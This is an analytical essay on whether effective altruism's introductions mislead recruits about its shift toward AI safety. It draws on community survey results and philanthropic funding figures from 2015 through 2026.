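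The organiser proposed adding a page of data, updated each year, to the introductory fellowship. It would show where EA's money goes, which organisations attend its conferences and how members rank the causes. It would also present the movement's turn toward AI as a case study for students to debate, including whether the turn was a rational response to evidence or a product of the group's culture. The organiser accepted that a two-minute pitch has no room for funding figures, but thought honesty mattered most in the later conversations, when people decide whether to get seriously involved.

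This case involves little of what critics usually allege. The student had not come for bednets, the organiser wanted her to stay whatever she worked on, and nobody pressed her toward AI. The group only left out something she would have wanted to know, yet the organiser used the phrase "bait and switch" and called the practice "deception by omission". An organiser can evidently make someone feel baited without meaning to.

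### What cause neutrality promises

Several readers agreed with the Bath organiser about openness but thought the post misused the term "cause neutrality". One pointed out that people who are open to any cause still have to rank causes by the size of each problem, how neglected it is and how much progress they can make on it. This reader argued that if a few causes then receive most of the money and attention, people have used neutrality properly, because it never meant equal support for every cause.

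This is right about the term, and it answers the complaint that unequal funding is hypocritical, but not the complaint about introductions. Suppose a scholarship fund accepts applications in every subject, judges them all fairly, and has given nine of its last ten awards to engineers. A historian asks whether it is worth applying. If the fund describes its fair procedure but doesn't mention the engineers, its answer is true but misleads the historian. The reader who defended neutrality similarly conceded that it would be a problem if people were told that EA treats all causes equally and later found out otherwise.

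An organiser might answer that students should reason about causes for themselves before they hear the movement's conclusions, as a maths teacher has pupils attempt a problem before showing them the solution. That is a good reason to leave the case for AI until later in the course, but not to withhold the funding figures, which are facts about the organisation a student is thinking of joining. Students who know that most of the money goes to one cause can still reason for themselves about whether it should.

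The appeal to neutrality also assumes that the ranking remains open to revision. A second commenter doubted this, writing that EA was currently neither neutral between causes nor undecided about them. 80,000 Hours said in 2025 that it would change its approach if the evidence changed, but that it now had a "reasonably high threshold" for doing so. It has since come to think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and has kept its focus on AI. That may well be the right response to a modest change in a forecast. But an organisation that introduces itself only by its method gives a less accurate picture the more firmly it holds its conclusion.

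### What organisers could say instead

The easiest remedy is to list many causes. The list fits on a leaflet, and anyone who reads it will have heard of AI, but it doesn't show how much attention each cause gets. The Bath student's organiser already talked about causes broadly, and a student who sees climate change, pandemics and AI side by side will probably assume that they get comparable attention.

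Disclosing the actual priorities, as the organiser proposed, corrects that assumption. It lets people with other interests leave before they have spent weeks on a course, or stay knowing that they will be in a minority. The organiser worried most that disclosure would drive away the people most likely to challenge the priorities, leaving a group whose members agreed with each other even more. The reply in the same post was that these people already leave, but later and more disappointed. Disclosure probably does lose some recruits, but they are people who would have joined under a misunderstanding.

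A researcher who had recently joined the AI company Anthropic suggested in 2022 that organisers should go further and lead with existential risk. The researcher argued that people have enough reason to work on these risks if they accept either that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within the author's lifetime, or that engineered pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. Organisers could then skip the philosophy about future generations, and recruits could not say they had been promised work on bednets. But one critic objected that this pitch would misrepresent a community in which many people work on other things, and leave them "out in the cold". The researcher also admitted that a similarly narrow pitch could once have produced a movement against global poverty that never took up longtermism.

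MacAskill, discussing the same choice in 2022, preferred to lead with longtermism. He wanted to promote the goal he believed in most firmly, because people recruited by fear of AI might drift away if AI progress slowed. He also considered how people would react to the message. He observed that many people hated the idea of AI risk, while saying that he and most people working on existential risk thought AI accounted for the large majority of it. He said all this publicly, and his first reason didn't depend on the second, but newcomers who heard only about future generations would not have guessed how much of the concern was about AI.

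Separate AI safety groups avoid much of the difficulty, since students who join one know what it is for. The former manager of CEA's grants thinks that anyone whose real motive is to supply people to AI safety would be more honest to recruit for it directly. But people who start in one cause have fewer occasions to compare it with others, and AI safety may lose recruits who were sceptical at first and changed their minds through EA. One commenter in a 2022 debate about splitting the movement, who favoured cause-specific groups as well, wrote that for someone who put existential risk far ahead of other causes, interfering with the route from EA into that work was "the last thing you'd want to do". Some people might resist separation for this reason, even if it made recruitment clearer.

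CEA's answer is "principles-first" groups, which its head of groups, Jessica McCurdy, presented in *Rekindling the Fire* as places for discussion and for acting on one's own values. If organisers teach students how to compare problems and then let them reach their own conclusions, choosing to work on malaria is an acceptable outcome. Of the remedies, this is the closest to what EA has always said it offers. It is also the easiest to adopt in name only, because a group can teach the principles sincerely and still not tell students where most of the money goes.

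The former grants manager agrees with the idea but doubts that CEA practises it. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* acknowledges that CEA welcomes people who favour different causes and judges conference applicants by their grasp of EA's principles. But it argues that an organisation that measures success by growth and career changes will tend to lead people to answers it has already chosen. CEA could meet much of this objection by giving organisers as much credit for a member who chooses a malaria charity after careful reasoning as for one who goes into AI safety.

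## Whether people and money moved from global health to AI

Many members have changed causes since joining the movement, so CEA's incentives for organisers may matter. In the movement's 2019 survey, run by Rethink Charity, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question said they now put a different cause first from the one they had favoured on joining. The researchers sorted 784 written descriptions of people's earlier causes, and 57% named global poverty, followed by climate change at 11%. The question did not cover what people had switched to, but when the researchers made everyone choose one broad cause, just over half of those who had changed chose the long-term future.

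These figures imply that just under a quarter of all respondents had left global poverty. If half of them moved to the long-term future, the same share as among everyone who changed cause, about one respondent in eight had made the move that critics describe. That is too many to dismiss, but it is a minority, and 45% of those who chose the long-term future had not changed cause since joining. Global poverty was also likely to be the cause most people left, because so many had started with it.

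Elsey and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, compared members by how engaged they said they were, using about 3,000 people's answers from November and December 2022. They divided most causes into longtermist ones, such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear risk, and "neartermist" ones, mainly global poverty and mental health. Among the highly engaged, 47% gave their top rating only to a longtermist cause and 13% only to a neartermist one. Among the less engaged, the figures were 26% and 31%. The rest gave both kinds their top rating or preferred something else, such as animal welfare, which Elsey and Moss put in neither group.

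The Bath organiser's post, *Should EA Introductions Be More Transparent About the State of Cause Prioritization?*, wrongly credits these figures to the 2024 survey. In that survey, AI risk tied with global health for first place among the roughly 1,850 people who rated the causes. Global health had been clearly ahead in 2015. The organiser also infers from the 2022 figures that people "systematically shift" toward longtermism as they become more involved, but this is one of several possible explanations.

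### Conversion or departure

Suppose 100 people join a group, 60 of them favouring global health and 40 favouring AI. Over the next few years, 40% of each side leaves for ordinary reasons, such as a new job, so 36 global health supporters and 24 AI supporters remain. Of those 36 global health supporters, 16 switch to favouring AI. The group now has 20 members who favour global health and 40 who favour AI.

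In a second group with the same starting numbers, nobody changes their mind, but 40 of the global health supporters leave because they find little there for them. All the AI supporters stay. This group also ends up with 20 members who favour global health and 40 who favour AI. A survey of members' current views would give the same result for both groups, although 16 people switched causes in the first and none in the second.

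I made up the numbers, but losing 40 people in 100 is realistic.

 

*EA Survey 2018 Series How Long Do EAs Stay in EA* estimated that close to 60% of people stay, although different methods gave estimates from 16% to 74%. Its author guessed that most people who left did so for mundane reasons, such as graduating or changing careers. Such departures would shift the balance between global health and AI only if supporters of one left more often than supporters of the other.

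There is evidence for both conversion and selective departure, though the evidence for departure is weaker. The 2019 answers show conversion, since many respondents said they had changed their minds. Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* covers 398 people who responded in December 2023 and early January 2024. In that survey, 39% said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% said they had become more engaged. Of the 304 who gave reasons for any dissatisfaction, 22% named the ranking of causes as a very important reason, and 16% complained specifically of too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. But nearly as many named leadership or scandals as named the ranking of causes, and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, had collapsed a year earlier. People who had left altogether were also unlikely to answer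 the survey.

Two other things could produce the same split. People who favour AI may find it easier to become highly engaged, because EA offers them more jobs and events. Newcomers have also changed, so more of them may have arrived already worried about AI rather than switching to it later. People in their first year in 2018 to 2020 were much more favourable to longtermism than first-year members had been in 2015, although the survey questions had changed in between.

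### Whether recruits would have come anyway

The last of the charge's four premises is that recruits would have stayed away if they had known the movement's priorities. Elsey and Moss report on a supplementary survey that about 600 people took in December 2023 and January 2024, though not all of them answered every question. Respondents were asked whether they would still have got involved if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. A majority, 57.2%, thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not.

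The survey question described a bigger change than the charge requires. People who came for bednets had to imagine an EA that did little about global health, while the charge concerns an EA that funded bednets but said less about AI than it should have. Some people who would have avoided the first would have joined the second, so 31.5% may be too high. It may also be too low, because the survey mostly missed people who had joined, felt misled and left. The answers also include people who came for AI or animals. The premise is probably false of most members who stayed, but it could well be true of a substantial minority.

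### The money since 2015

The same survey asked how EA should divide its resources. On average, respondents allocated 29.7% to global health and development, 23.2% to AI risk and 16% to other existential risks. Global health received an estimated share of more than 29.7% of actual spending in 2019, while EA leaders polled that year wanted it to receive less than that. So for some years the movement spent a larger share on global health than its members or leaders wanted.

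Open Philanthropy made its first longtermist grant in 2015. *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a tally of public grant records, found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. The tally left out causes such as criminal justice reform, which had received about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's money. For 2022, it had so far recorded $139.5 million in longtermist grants, including $97 million from FTX. Most of that year's recorded longtermist money therefore came from a new donor and had not been diverted from health charities.

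*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore 2026), a memo for Giving What We Can, is the best overview of more recent years. Moore estimates that organisations in this field moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) held steady at about $650 million a year from 2022, then grew to about $1 billion. GiveWell held steady at about $200 million a year from 2021, then grew to about $490 million, not counting money from Coefficient Giving. The dollar amounts by cause in this table are Moore's rounded totals multiplied by his rough percentages.

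| Source of money, 2025 | Total | Global health | Global catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | 35% ($350 million) | 50% ($500 million) |
| GiveWell | $490 million | 100% ($490 million) | None |
| Everyone else | $490 million | 40% ($200 million) | 20% ($100 million) |
| All | $2 billion | 50% ($1 billion) | 30% ($600 million) |

Global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI and pandemics, had received about 20% of the total in 2024. Their share rose to about 30%, and the amount rose from about $240 million to $600 million. Global health funding from outside Coefficient Giving also roughly doubled, from a little over $300 million to nearly $700 million. Among the smaller organisations, the share for catastrophic risks fell from 30% to 20%, but the amount stayed at about $100 million because the total had grown.

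The Bath organiser had suggested telling newcomers that most EA funding goes to AI safety and other longtermist causes. A commenter doubted this, citing GiveWell, and Moore's figures support the commenter. The organiser's claim is roughly true of Coefficient Giving but not of EA funding as a whole.

### Both causes grew in 2026

According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

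Coefficient Giving increased its global health giving just as sharply. It had planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, but in July it raised that to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). A month later Coefficient Giving (2026) announced the largest grant in its history. Together with GiveWell, it gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million to distribute about 90 million bednets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which GiveWell estimates will prevent roughly 67,000 deaths.

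That grant is hard to reconcile with the idea that the nets were only ever bait. But the increase for GiveWell may not last as long as the one for AI. While Coefficient Giving calls the GiveWell money a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state", it intends to keep expanding its AI work for as long as it finds good opportunities. Under the original plan, AI safety would have received more than five times as much in 2026 as GiveWell's recommendations, although Coefficient Giving also funds other health work.

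Coefficient Giving is increasing its global health giving mainly because it expects much more philanthropic money in the coming years, from Good Ventures and others, and wants health charities to be ready for it. Its *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) admits that this money depends on volatile assets and may never arrive. AI is a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures think that advanced AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that health charities would need less money later, which favors spending sooner.

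### How grant totals mislead

Some of these figures overlap. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each announced the $276 million grant for nets as its largest ever, but this was a single grant, with $212 million from Coefficient Giving and $64 million from GiveWell. Part of the $212 million is already included in Coefficient Giving's $1 billion commitment. In *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date*, GiveWell expects its 2026 grantmaking to approach or exceed $1 billion, and adding that to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would count much of the same money twice.

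Yearly totals also depend on whether grants are counted when they are promised or when they are paid. The bednet grant appears in the 2026 announcements, but the campaigns run from 2027 to 2029. A funder that makes several three-year grants in one year may seem to abandon the cause the next year, even though it is still paying for the same work. The 2022 tally counted about $400 million for global health in 2021, while GiveWell reported directing more than $500 million. The compiler suspected that the gap came partly from GiveWell's different accounting year and partly from money that Open Philanthropy had promised in 2021 but recorded later.

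Grant labels can also distort the totals. One reader of *Historical EA funding data* concluded from its downloaded records that Open Philanthropy had put only $1.8 million into AI so far in 2022. The compiler replied that the download kept only one label per grant, so one AI grant of over $13 million was labelled only "longtermism".

In November 2025, an EA Forum member posted an analysis concluding that EA grantmaking had been falling since 2022 and that AI and other longtermist priorities were now crowding out global health. Reporting delays had left its data incomplete. The author had estimated GiveWell's 2025 grants by doubling the figure for the first half of the year, but readers pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million, some $155 million more than this estimate. They also noted that Open Philanthropy's public database might be missing as much as half of its 2025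 spending on catastrophic risks. The analysis also left out several growing funders. After adding the missing data, the author withdrew some of the original observations and accepted that the new figures contradicted the claim of an overall decline.

In *EA Grants Database*, Foerster (2026) has since introduced a website that automatically collects the grants funders publish. On the day of the announcement, a reader noticed that the site showed no Coefficient Giving grants after September, and Foerster fixed the problem. Even a complete copy of those records would leave out grants that funders had not yet published.

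### Whose money moved

There is no sign that AI's share grew because malaria donations to GiveWell ended up in AI research, which would be a bait-and-switch in nearly the ordinary commercial sense. All the money GiveWell moved in 2025 went to global health, even though it received about $199 million of that year's donations through its unrestricted fund.

Most of the growth came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2025 Coefficient Giving accounted for about $500 million of the $600 million that went to catastrophic risks. Moskovitz and Tuna worked with GiveWell before they funded AI safety, so a critic could argue that they were the most valuable recruits. But at GiveWell they had paid for the search that led them to AI. They were free to choose their own causes, and they still fund nets.

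Individual members give far less. Giving What We Can's roughly 20,000 donors and pledgers record just over $80 million in donations a year, according to its *2025 Impact evaluation*. That is less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. Some of these members have probably moved their own giving from health to AI, but it is hard to say how many. The EA Survey stopped asking about donations to individual charities in 2020, according to a reply in *Most recent EA giving prioritization survey*.

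Critics can answer that the reputation effective altruism gained from funding bednets mattered more than the restricted gifts themselves. Even if a donor requires a charity to spend a gift on nets, nobody can stop the movement from using the resulting reputation to attract talented people to AI, which is what Gleiberman's "credibility bridge" describes. Critics can also point to the prominence of AI organisations at the London events that the Bath organiser described, and to 80,000 Hours' turn to AI.

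This is a better argument than the one about diverted donations, but conference stalls are weak evidence for it. One commenter noted that global health has many funders and employers outside EA, whereas AI safety depends heavily on the movement. A student who wants to fight malaria can find work without attending an EA conference, so AI organisations would be prominent at these conferences even if EA had redirected nobody. The closest measure of redirected talent is the 2019 estimate of one respondent in eight, which counts people who changed their ranking of causes, whether or not they changed careers.
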